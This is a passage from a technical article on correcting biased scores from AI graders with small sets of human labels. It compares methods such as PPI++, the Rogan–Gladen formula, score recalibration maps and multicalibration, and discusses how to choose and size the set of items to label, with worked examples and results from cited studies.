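| Rogan–Gladen | 0.046 | 120 | 0.038 | 64 |
| Mean residual, λ = 1 | 0.031 | 263 | 0.024 | 155 |
| Mean residual, best λ | 0.028 | 320 | 0.018 | 264 |

At θ = 0.9 the best weight is about 0.40. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at the best weight, so the plain correction (λ = 1) has lower variance than λ = 0 only when the best weight is above 0.5. An evaluator can therefore tell from the estimated weight whether the plain correction would lower or raise the variance.

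At the best weight, using the grader reduces the variance of the estimate by a share r², where r is the correlation between the grader's marks and the human labels. With unlimited grading, m labels give the same precision as m/(1 − r²) labels without the grader. The example grader at θ = 0.5 has r² = 0.375, so an evaluator needs 37.5% fewer labels for the same precision. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by 80% requires 0.89. If the grader marks only n items, the variance reduction and the best weight both shrink by the factor n/(n + m). With 1,000 graded items, the example grader makes 200 labels as precise as about 291, compared with 320 under unlimited grading, so the first 1,000 marks provide most of the benefit.

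In practice the evaluator must estimate the weight from the trusted set, and the estimate is poor when that set is small. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, using a test that should wrongly declare one of them better 5% of the time. With 20 labels and 800 graded items, the standard test based on PPI++ did so in up to 12.3% of runs. The rate was still 10.4% when the simulated scores were normally distributed instead of heavy-tailed. When they supplied the true variances and covariance, the rate fell to about 5% or below, so most of the excess came from estimating those quantities with too few labels.

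Their remedy is a permutation test. It randomly flips the signs of the score differences many times, repeats the whole calculation with a new weight each time, and counts how often chance alone produces a result as large as the observed one. This kept the error rate near 5% in every configuration. The test requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically, and it detects fewer real differences than the standard test, especially when there are few labels.

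### Two corrections in one framework

Chen and colleagues used *influence functions*, a tool from mathematical statistics, to analyze both the Rogan–Gladen formula and the mean residual. An influence function gives the amount by which each observation shifts an estimate. In large samples, the estimate's error is the average of these shifts, so their variance determines the estimate's precision. Each problem has one influence function with the smallest variance, called the *efficient* one, and no well-behaved estimator can be more precise in large samples than the one it describes.

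Let μ be the chance that an output is good, given the grader's mark. The efficient influence function for an item is

μ − θ + (label − μ) / (share of items with labels),

where the last term applies only to items in the trusted set. An estimator built on it replaces every mark with μ, averages over all items, and adds the mean difference between the labels and μ. This is the same recipe as before with a better starting value. For the example grader, μ is 0.75 after a pass and 0.125 after a fail, and the plain correction uses 1 and 0.

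PPI++ assumes that μ lies on a straight line. With only two possible marks, this assumption always holds, because a straight line passes through any two points. The maximum-likelihood estimate described in the previous section also reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore find that the methods have a fixed order of precision for pass-or-fail marks in large samples. PPI++ with the best weight, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator tie for first, followed by the plain mean residual and then Rogan–Gladen. The last two are equally precise only if the grader is perfect. The proof assumes that the trusted set is drawn at random and that J is above zero.

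Each run of their simulations had 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 on average had human labels. The true pass rate varied from 10% to 90%, and Se and Sp from 0.6 to 0.8. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the plain correction. When Se and Sp were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones. With about 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen also had a noticeable bias. A set that small may contain only three good outputs, in which case the estimate of Se was typically off by 0.3. Maximum likelihood gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++, but they contained the true rate closer to 90% of the time.

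With more than two possible marks, the corrections no longer always give equally wide intervals. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader that sorted outputs into three grades, where the true average quality was 1 in the lowest grade, 2 in the middle one and between 3 and 9 in the highest. When the highest grade's average was 3, quality rose in a straight line with grade, and all the corrections gave equally wide intervals. As that average rose, the intervals from every correction still contained the true overall average as often as they should, but those from PPI++ became wider than those from methods that estimated a separate average for each grade or fitted a smooth curve. If a rubric's top grade stands for much better work than the one below it, a correction that allows for a curved relation between score and quality therefore needs fewer labels than PPI++ for the same precision.

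Chen and colleagues also ran the other corrections on their Chatbot Arena comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Interval width | Coverage of the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | not comparable | from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| Mean residual, λ = 1 | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
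| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |

Intervals computed from the raw marks were reliable only where the grader's errors happened to cancel out. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, for example, they contained the true rate almost every time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and never for Qwen3-235B.

The table omits the simplest alternative, an interval computed from the human votes alone. For a trusted set of 41 to 49 votes near a 50% win rate, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, which is narrower than any in the table. The theory explains why the graders helped so little. A grader increases the effective number of labels by about 2%, or one vote, at the lowest J among them (0.14) and by about 25%, or about ten votes, at the highest (0.46). The experiment is good evidence that the corrected intervals are valid, but it gives no evidence that they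 save labels on this task.

In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues describe the residual-based approach as "often, though not always, more reliable" than the error-rate approach. The qualification is sensible, because the residual-based approach is always more reliable only when samples are large and trusted sets are drawn at random.

### When the grader is no better than the system it grades

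The most capable systems are the hardest to evaluate this way, because the available graders may be weaker than they are. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no debiasing method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For pass-or-fail marks, a short argument explains the factor of two. If a grader marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, its mark is right exactly when its own answer is right. A grader that is "no more accurate than the model" therefore agrees with the humans on at most a share θ of the outputs.

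A grader that passed every output would agree with the humans on a share θ of them, the share that the humans pass. Failing a bad output raises this agreement, and failing a good one lowers it by the same amount. So if a grader's agreement is no higher than θ, at least half of the outputs it fails are good.

If a grader's passes are at least as trustworthy as its fails, J is not negative, and the chance μ that an output is good lies between 0.5 and 1 whether the grader passes or fails it. The average of μ over all outputs is θ. Its variance is largest, at (1 − θ)(θ − 0.5), when μ takes only the values 0.5 and 1. Subtracting this from the variance of a human label, θ(1 − θ), leaves at least (1 − θ)/2 that the marks cannot remove. The variance of human labels alone is 2θ times this minimum. With a weaker grader, m human labels can therefore give at most the precision of 2θ · m human labels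 alone, which is at most twice as many because θ cannot exceed 1.

The limit is tighter for systems that fail often. At θ = 0.7, labels combined with the grader can match at most 1.4 times as many labels used alone, and at θ = 0.5 the grader adds nothing. The limit is also hard to reach, because a grader must catch every bad output and wrongly fail exactly as many good ones. At θ = 0.9, the example grader agrees with the humans on 88% of outputs and so counts as weaker than the system. The limit would allow 200 labels to match 360, but the table above gives 264. Even a grader with high agreement can be limited in this way. If 98% of a system's outputs are good, a grader with 98% agreement still can't save more than half of the labels. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings "even more modest" than the theoretical limit.

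The limit relies on treating a grader's accuracy at marking as its accuracy at answering, but the two are the same only when the grader has to solve the task itself. A grader with a reference answer, a detailed rubric or the ability to run code may mark outputs far better than it could produce them, so it could do better than the limit. Confidence scores can also help, but only if outputs with some low scores are more often bad than good. Otherwise, μ stays above 0.5 and the limit is unchanged.

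The limit also assumes that the evaluator learns the grader's errors only from this trusted set. If Se and Sp were already known exactly from another setting, the Rogan–Gladen formula could estimate θ from the grader's marks without new labels, and the estimate's error would shrink as the grader marked more items. Reusing a correction can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by far more than half, but it assumes that the error rates have stayed the same.

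Larger savings reported in the literature don't necessarily contradict the bound. Sargent and colleagues reduced the cost of ranking models by up to 53% in synthetic experiments, but that figure measures evaluation costs rather than labels saved, and those costs also fall when a platform can favour cheaper comparisons.

### Savings measured on translations

Machine translation is a good test of these predictions because human raters have scored large sets of outputs from many systems. Gao and colleagues used six datasets from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. Each dataset contains 1,098 to 1,955 inputs and translations from 11 to 17 systems, with scores from humans and from 25 to 35 automatic metrics. The metrics include learned models such as MetricX and COMET, and older formulas such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference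 translation.

Gao and colleagues wanted to estimate the difference in human score between two systems. For each input they took the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores. With many unlabelled items, the share of labels that a metric saves is the squared correlation between these differences. They averaged it over all pairs of systems. The most useful metric in four of the datasets gave these results:

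| Dataset | Best metric | Labels saved | Correlation of system averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 0.94 |
| 2022, English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 0.95 |
| 2022, Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.94 |
| 2023, English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.99 |

BLEU saved between 0.5% and 1.4% on the three datasets from 2022. Such small savings may surprise a developer, because metrics are often judged by the correlation in the last column, which is between the metric's average for each system and the human average. Averaging over a thousand or more inputs removes most of the noise in single scores, so this correlation can be close to 1 even when the metric is a poor guide to any one translation. How much a metric helps to correct an average depends instead on how well its scores match human scores on single translations.

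Comparing two systems is also harder than scoring one. On the English–German data, the average correlation between metric and human scores was 0.33 for single systems and 0.23 for the difference between two systems. Two systems' scores on the same sentence both reflect how difficult the sentence is. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared part, which the metrics may predict better than the rest.

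Having humans score both systems on the same inputs also saves labels by itself. Using different inputs for each system would have raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 128% to 181% on the three 2022 datasets, and by 16% to 56% on the other three. On the 2022 datasets, using the same inputs therefore cuts the number of labels needed by more than half, which is several times the saving from the best metric.

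Gao and colleagues checked the formula by resampling. They counted how many labels each test needed to detect a known difference 80% of the time, then compared the number of labels each metric saved to the metric's squared correlation. Across metrics, the two quantities correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. They also tested GEMBA, a grader based on a large language model. The 95% intervals computed from its scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

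These figures come from one kind of task and from metrics entered between 2022 and 2024, so they don't show how many labels a current grader would save on other tasks, such as marking medical answers. A developer can estimate that saving before paying for more grading, by squaring the correlation between marks and labels in the trusted set. A small set tends to overstate the saving, because a squared correlation is never negative and chance pushes it upwards. A grader that marks at random will appear to save about 5% of the labels on average with a set of 20, and about 0.5% with a set of 200.

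## Recalibrating the grader's scores item by item

At a true pass rate of 50%, the most precise form of the mean-residual correction replaces the example grader's passes with 0.75 and its fails with 0.125. This score map has only two inputs, pass and fail. A grader that returns scores between 0 and 1 needs a map with a value for every possible score.

### Measuring calibration

Let s be an output's score and y its human label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The scores are calibrated if, for every s, humans pass a fraction s of the outputs with that score.

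Three measures are common:

- *Expected calibration error* groups outputs into bins with similar scores, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average score and the share that humans passed, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (s − y)².
- *Log loss* is the average of −ln(s) for outputs that humans pass and −ln(1 − s) for outputs that they fail. It punishes confident mistakes heavily.

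If the example grader's marks are treated as scores of 1 and 0, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.20. Its Brier score is also 0.20, because it is wrong on 20 outputs in 100. Mapping the marks to 0.75 and 0.125 cuts the calibration error to zero but the Brier score only to 0.156. The remaining error comes from good and bad outputs that get the same mark, which no map of the mark alone can separate. Calibration is not enough to make a grader useful, since a grader that returned 0.5 for every output in this batch would also have a calibration error of zero, with a Brier score of 0.25.

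A small trusted set makes the calibration error look larger than it is. In a bin of ten outputs with a true pass share of 80%, the observed pass share differs from the true one by about 10 points on average through chance alone, even if every score is perfectly calibrated.

Measuring a grader's confidence in a different way does not remove the need for a recalibration map. Tian and colleagues found the 39-point gap for GPT-4o by asking the model to state its confidence. The gap was 47 points when they counted how often ten repeated gradings agreed, and 45 points when they used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers.

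### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The simplest map, *temperature scaling*, has one adjustable number, T. It converts a score s to odds, s/(1 − s), divides the logarithm of the odds by T, and converts the result back to a score. With T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.95, with odds of 19 to 1, becomes 0.81, with odds of about 4.4 to 1. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident grader, and a T below 1 pushes them away. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the trusted set.

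Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and never moves other scores across it, so it can't correct a grader that scores everything too high. The least accurate model in Tian and colleagues' test chose correctly in 20% of pairs, with an average confidence of about 94%. No positive temperature can bring that confidence below 50%.

*Platt scaling* uses two numbers, a and b, instead of one. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a and then adds b. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. Platt scaling can correct leniency as well as overconfidence, but the map is still a smooth S-shaped curve.

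*Isotonic regression* replaces the curve with one requirement, that a higher score never maps to a lower value. Among all such maps, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the trusted set. Suppose that five outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their human labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The map then sends 0.2 to 0, both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, and both 0.7 and 0.9 to 1. The mapped values have the same average as the labels, 0.6, as they do for any trusted set. The map is flat below the lowest labelled score and above the highest, because there are no labels there.

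### How many labels each map needs

A map overfits when it follows chance patterns in the trusted set that don't recur in new outputs. In large samples, fitting k numbers to m labels raises the log loss on new outputs by roughly k/(2m). The increase is about 1/(2m) for temperature scaling, which fits one number, and 1/m for Platt scaling, which fits two.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied temperature scaling and Platt scaling to the stated confidence of Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five sets of paired answers. On the three largest sets, the raw log loss was between 0.73 and 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling reduced the log loss by 0.06 to 0.12 across the five sets. Platt scaling gave the same results to two decimal places, so its second parameter brought no visible benefit.

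With 50 labels, overfitting reduces the gain by about 0.01 for temperature scaling and 0.02 for Platt scaling, so either map would still help a grader this overconfident. If a grader is already close to calibrated and the possible gain is only 0.01, temperature scaling needs about 50 labels just to offset the overfitting, and Platt scaling needs about 100.

Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters, because more labels allow more steps. The value of each step is the average of the labels in it. If the true pass rate in a step is 80%, ten labels give a standard error of 13 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 64 labels, so a map with five such steps needs 320. The ends of the map are especially unreliable. If 90% of the highest-scoring outputs are good, there is a 35% chance that humans pass all of the top ten in the trusted set, in which case the map assigns a probability of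 1 to every output that scores as high. Several hundred labels are a sensible minimum for decisions about single outputs. Estimating an average takes fewer, because errors in different steps partly cancel.

### Adding answer length to the map

The maps described so far assign the same value to any two outputs with the same score. Suppose that among outputs scoring 0.8, humans pass 85% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones, and the trusted set contains equal numbers of each. A map based only on the score assigns 0.75 to both. It will then rate a system that writes only long answers 10 points too high and one that writes only short answers 10 points too low.

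Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a method, CJE, that can include length or other features. It has two stages:

1. Fit a flexible curve that predicts the human label from the grader's score and the answer's length. The predicted value serves as an index of quality.
2. Rank the outputs by this index and use isotonic regression to turn the ranks into expected labels.

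The first stage lets the expected label fall as the score rises if the labels show that pattern. The second stage keeps the average mapped value on the trusted set equal to the average label, whatever model the first stage uses.

CJE estimates a system's average quality by applying the mean-residual correction to the mapped scores. It computes each residual using a map fitted without that output's label. Otherwise, the map would partly reproduce the labels it learned from, and the residuals would be too small.

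### Why the interval must include the map's uncertainty

A different trusted set would have produced a different map, and all the mapped scores would have shifted together. As with errors in Se and Sp, grading more outputs doesn't reduce this error.

Suppose the example grader marks 1,000 outputs and its map comes from 200 other outputs with human labels. If the map were exact, the average mapped score would have a standard error of about 0.010. But the map's value of 0.75 comes from about 120 labels and its value of 0.125 from about 80. Including the uncertainty in these two values raises the standard error to about 0.030. A nominal 95% interval that treats the map as exact would contain the true pass rate only about half the time.

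Landesberg and Narayan compared three ways to calculate the interval, using 250 to 2,500 prompts, of which either 5% or 25% had trusted labels. When they treated the map as exact, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs. They then refitted the map several times, leaving out a different part of the trusted set each time, and added the resulting spread to the variance. This raised coverage to between 70% and 89%, but it accounted only for the map's variability, not its bias.

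The third method's coverage was 93% to 99%. It adds the average residual to remove the bias. It also uses a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples of the prompts, with repetition, and refits the map on each. Coverage was already 93% to 94% with 250 prompts, of which only about a dozen had trusted labels. A valid interval can still be wide. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, uncertainty about the map made up about 90% of the total variance.

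### The CJE benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gives deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the grader. They varied the number of prompts and the share with trusted labels, and made 50 random draws for each combination.

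| Method | Error | 95% interval coverage | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.083 | 0% | 90.9% |
| Map of the score | 0.023 | about 95% | 91.8% |
| Map of the score and length | 0.026 | about 95% | 94.4% |

The error is the root mean squared error of a system's estimated average on a scale from 0 to 1. The error and coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system, because the map did not hold for it.

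The maps removed about 70% of the error but changed the order much less, because an error that all systems share doesn't affect their order. Adding length improved the ranking, because length bias affects some systems more than others, but slightly increased the average error. Four of the ten pairs in the ranking figures are easy because they include the unhelpful system. If every method ordered these four correctly, accuracy on the other six rose from about 85% to 91%.

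All of the trusted labels in this benchmark came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much as the grader. Landesberg and Narayan used it in place of the experts or users who would normally supply the labels. The benchmark therefore tests whether a map can predict an expensive model's scores from those of a cheaper model by the same developer. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the error doesn't appear in the results. The averages in the table also include runs in which every output had a trusted label, so no grader was needed. In a more realistic setting, which used nearly all the prompts with labels on 5% of them, the map with length put 99% of pairs in the right order.

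### Comparison with the error-rate correction

In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared CJE with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The grader, GPT-4o mini, had an average J of 0.41, and both methods had the same number of trusted labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs pass-or-fail marks, so they tried several thresholds for converting the scores and kept the best, 0.6.

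| Method | Error | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJE | 0.004 | ±1.5 points | 96.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, best threshold | 0.061 | ±13.6 points | 98.9% |

Converting scores to pass-or-fail marks discards information that a recalibration map keeps. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, scores of 0.62 and 0.98 both become a pass, although the second output is much more likely to be good.

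The full score probably doesn't explain all of the ninefold difference in interval width, because Rogan–Gladen is less precise than PPI++ even on the same marks. With a true rate of 50%, Se = Sp and unlimited grading, a J of 0.41 makes the Rogan–Gladen interval about 2.4 times as wide as the PPI++ interval. Comparing CJE with PPI++ would have isolated the benefit of the full score.

Landesberg and Narayan also tested what happens when the trusted set and the test batch have different pass rates, which the Rogan–Gladen formula is known to handle. They varied the share of positive labels in the trusted set and kept the test batch at about 51%. CJE's estimates were 14 points too low when the trusted set had 30% positives and 14 points too high when it had 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.7 points of the true rate on average. For the example grader, the share of passes that are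 good falls from 75% to 43% when the true pass rate falls from 50% to 20%, so a map that still assigns 0.75 to every pass gives scores that are far too high.

### Calibrating within many groups at once

A score can be calibrated on average and still be biased for an identifiable group of items. Suppose a grader prefers one answer with a confidence of 0.8, and humans agree 90% of the time when that answer is the shorter one but only 70% of the time when it is the longer one. If the two cases are equally common, humans agree 80% of the time overall, which matches the grader's confidence, but that confidence is too low when the preferred answer is shorter and too high when it is longer.

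Fitting a separate map for each group is difficult because groups overlap. An answer can be longer than the other, appear first and come from the grader's own model family. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, most of which would have few or no labels.

*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects scores without splitting the data into every combination. It finds a group and a band of scores in which the average residual is far from zero, adjusts those scores, and repeats until the average residual for every group and band is within a set limit of zero. Each substantial adjustment lowers the squared error, so the process can't return to an earlier set of scores.

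The limit c bounds the bias within each combination of group and score band. It applies to the average residual over all items, with residuals outside the combination counted as zero. The average residual inside the combination can therefore be at most c, in either direction, divided by the combination's share of all items. With c = 0.005, the bias can't exceed 5 points in a combination that holds 10% of all items, but it could reach 50 points in one that holds 1%, so the guarantee is weak for rare cases.

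*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies this idea to graders that compare two answers. Its method, CaLLM, converts each answer into an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents the text), subtracts one embedding from the other, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A program called MCGrad then uses decision trees to search these numbers and the grader's confidence for regions where the confidence is systematically wrong, so no one has to name the biases in advance.

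How well the guarantee covers a group depends on what the embeddings capture. Suppose the grader returns 0.5 for every pair, while the true rate is 60% in one half of the data and 40% in the other. If the embeddings don't distinguish the halves, the scores look perfectly calibrated, yet they are 10 points off in each half. CaLLM's bound depends on how much of the grader's error the embeddings miss, multiplied by how much of the group membership they miss. The method can therefore correct a bias without identifying the group, as long as the embeddings capture the error. When a developer knows of a bias, adding group membership as an input removes this source of error from the bound.

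The table shows calibration errors, in percent, for groups defined by which answer is longer. "Named" means that CaLLM also received the length, position and model-family groups as inputs.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raw | CaLLM | CaLLM, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
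| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The tests covered 14 combinations of dataset and bias, where the biases were position, length and model family. Without named groups, CaLLM had a lower error than temperature and Platt scaling in all 14, and a lower error than four methods designed for particular biases in 11. It also raised the grader's accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, which temperature scaling can't do because it never moves a score across 0.5. CaLLM's advantage in log loss was often modest. On PPE, temperature scaling reduced the log loss from 0.74 to 0.63, and CaLLM reduced it to 0.61. The advantage was larger on RewardBench, where temperature scaling reduced the log loss from 0.36 to 0.30, and CaLLM reduced it to 0.21.

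CaLLM needs many more labels than temperature scaling. It was fitted on four-fifths of each dataset, which meant about 570 labels on MT-Bench and 59,000 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The bias-specific methods beat it three times, all on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, with about 2,400 labels, it lowered the position error only from 7.4% to 6.9%. Asking the grader twice with the answers in swapped order and averaging the results gave 6.1% without any human labels. The MT-Bench results are inconclusive because the test sets were so small that most of the measured error could be noise.

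The datasets also differ in more than size, so these results don't establish a minimum number of labels. By the earlier rule, a linear map with 32 extra inputs would need roughly 400 labels before a log-loss gain of 0.04 outweighed the overfitting, and decision trees can overfit more easily. A developer with 200 labels would do better with temperature or Platt scaling, perhaps with one added feature for a known bias.

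### Labelled examples in the prompt

Another way to use labelled outputs is to show them to the grader. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a version of this at the evaluation company Composo AI. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and it got a question right only if it scored the correct answer higher than all three others.

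Adding one scored example to the prompt raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% when the example was a poor answer and to 72.4% when it was a good one. A good answer from a different category of question also gave 72.4%. The differences between examples are small next to the margin of error of about two points on each figure. When Lail and Markham averaged eight gradings of each answer, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with one.

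This is probably because the example reduced random variation in the scores, which averaging removes anyway. A single grading left 20.4% of questions tied for the top score, and averaging eight gradings cut this to 4.5%. By contrast, a one-sentence description of what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, added 2.1 points on top of averaging.

GPT-5.4 itself scored the examples, so the experiment shows the effect of giving the grader a reference point on its own scale. It did not test whether examples with human scores would teach the grader a different standard. It also measured only whether the right answer came first, not whether the scores were calibrated.

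Adding examples to the grader's prompt can change how it ranks outputs, which applying an increasing map to its scores can't do. But the examples also change the grader's error rates, so a developer who adds them has to regrade the trusted set and refit any correction. The trusted set can't include the outputs used as examples, because the prompt already contains their scores.

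## Which items to label, how many, and how far to trust the labels

A developer who can pay for 200 human labels must choose which 200 outputs to label, and that choice determines which corrections are valid. Suppose a batch has 1,000 outputs, half of them good, so the correct pass rate is 50%. The example grader (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.7) passes 600. The table shows the pass rate each method would report, ignoring sampling error, for three ways of choosing the trusted set.

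| Trusted set | Labels alone | Mean residual | Score map | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 bad, 50 good | 25% | 40% | 32% | 50% |
| 100 passes, 100 fails | 44% | 54% | 50% | 60% |

A random sample works with every method, so it is the safe default.

The second row is a set chosen to include many bad outputs, perhaps from an earlier review. Se and Sp stay the same, but the average residual changes from −10 points to −20. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they varied the share of good outputs in the trusted set from 25% to 75%, only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. That correction still requires the added bad outputs to be typical. If someone deliberately writes bad answers with obvious mistakes, the grader will catch more of them and the estimate of Sp will be too high.

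In the third row, the developer chooses which outputs to label by the grader's mark. This set contains too many fails, so Se appears to be 0.86 and Sp 0.78, and the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects almost nothing. The score map is unaffected because it uses only the share of good outputs among the passes and among the fails.

Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the estimates in the third row. The developer labelled 100 of 600 passes and 100 of 400 fails, so each labelled pass stands for six outputs and each labelled fail for four. With these weights, every method returns 50%. The second row can't be corrected this way because its chances of selection depend on how many good outputs the batch contains, which the developer is trying to find out.

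### Stratified and active selection

If a developer knows each task's chance of being selected for labelling, they can put more labels where the grader is weak. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grader that marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" well but does less well on answers about the best way to cook a hamburger. The paper's method divides the tasks into groups (*strata*) before any labelling. It then draws a fixed number of labels from each stratum, applies PPI++ there with a separate weight λ, and combines the results according to each stratum's share of the batch.

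Suppose half of the tasks are factual, with Se = Sp = 0.95, and half are open-ended, with Se = Sp = 0.65. Half of the outputs are good in each stratum. The best weight is 0.9 for the factual tasks and 0.3 for the open-ended ones, whereas unstratified PPI++ would use 0.6 for both. With unlimited grading, the best division gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share of the batch times the standard deviation of its weighted residuals. For 200 labels:

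| Plan | Factual | Open-ended | Standard error | Equivalent labels without strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, random sample | about 100 | about 100 | 0.028 | 200 |
| Separate weights | 100 | 100 | 0.026 | 233 |
| Separate weights, best division | 63 | 137 | 0.025 | 265 |

Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a stratified estimate of an average is never less precise than the PPI++ estimate, provided that each stratum's share of the labels matches its share of the items. In their experiments, stratifying gave considerably tighter intervals when the grader's accuracy varied between strata. Dividing the labels disproportionately can reduce precision. With 137 labels on the factual tasks and 63 on the open-ended ones, the standard error would be 0.031, which is higher than without strata.

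*Active selection* gives each item its own chance of being labelled. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2024 that favours items on which the grader is unsure, then weights each label by the inverse of its item's chance of selection. Suppose the grader is confident about 900 of 1,000 outputs and unsure about 100. Labelling the confident ones with a 5% chance and the unsure ones with a 55% chance uses about 100 labels. Each labelled confident item then represents 20 outputs, so finding one mistake among them moves the estimate by two points. The method therefore saves labels only if the grader's confidence tracks its errors, and it often doesn't. Every item must have some chance of being labelled, because errors on items that are never selected can't enter the estimate.

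Platforms that rank models by human votes have a strong reason to choose comparisons carefully. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the votes were compatible with the top model having any rank from 1 to 29. They show that a platform needs fewer randomly chosen comparisons when a grader predicts the votes better, and they give a procedure for learning how many it needs as votes come in.

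### Dividing the labels between good and bad outputs

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of labels between m₀ bad and m₁ good outputs so that the interval is as short as possible:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

For the example grader with a raw pass rate of 60%, the ratio is 0.667 × √3 = 1.15, so about 107 of 200 labels go to bad outputs and 93 to good ones. Bad outputs get more labels because the grader makes more mistakes on them.

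The derivation assumes that Se and Sp are close to 1. In that case, p is close to θ, and Sp(1 − Sp) is close to 1 − Sp. Minimising the earlier variance formula without these approximations gives

m₀/m₁ = [(1 − θ)/θ] · √[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))],

or 121 bad and 79 good outputs. The table compares the standard errors for 200 labels and unlimited grading:

| True pass rate | Equal split | Lee and colleagues' rule | Exact optimum | Random sample |
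|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 90% | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.038 |

The rule is clearly better than an equal split when the pass rate is far from 50%. But for this grader, a random sample does about as well, because it contains more of the common kind of output. The rule also doesn't account for how many outputs humans must label to find enough of the rarer kind. At a true pass rate of 90%, it requires about 50 bad outputs, and humans would have to label about 500 random outputs to find them. The rule is most useful to a developer who already has a large pool of human-labeled outputs and needs to choose which to use.

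The rule needs values for Se and Sp, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten bad outputs. As in their interval, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set. If the example grader gets nine of the good outputs and seven of the bad ones right, the rule gives 97 bad and 103 good outputs to label. If it gets ten of the good outputs right instead, the number of bad outputs to label rises to 114, and if it gets eight right, the number falls to 87. These differences matter little because the standard error stays between 0.045 and 0.047.

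### How many labels to buy

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the precision a study needs and calculate the number of labels. Let s be the desired standard error, which for a 95% interval of ±h is h/1.96. Let v = θ(1 − θ) be the variance of a human label, and r the correlation between marks and labels. With n graded outputs that have no human label, PPI++ needs

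m = [ v − s²n + √( (v − s²n)² + 4s²n · v(1 − r²) ) ] / (2s²)

labels. With unlimited grading, this becomes m = v(1 − r²)/s².

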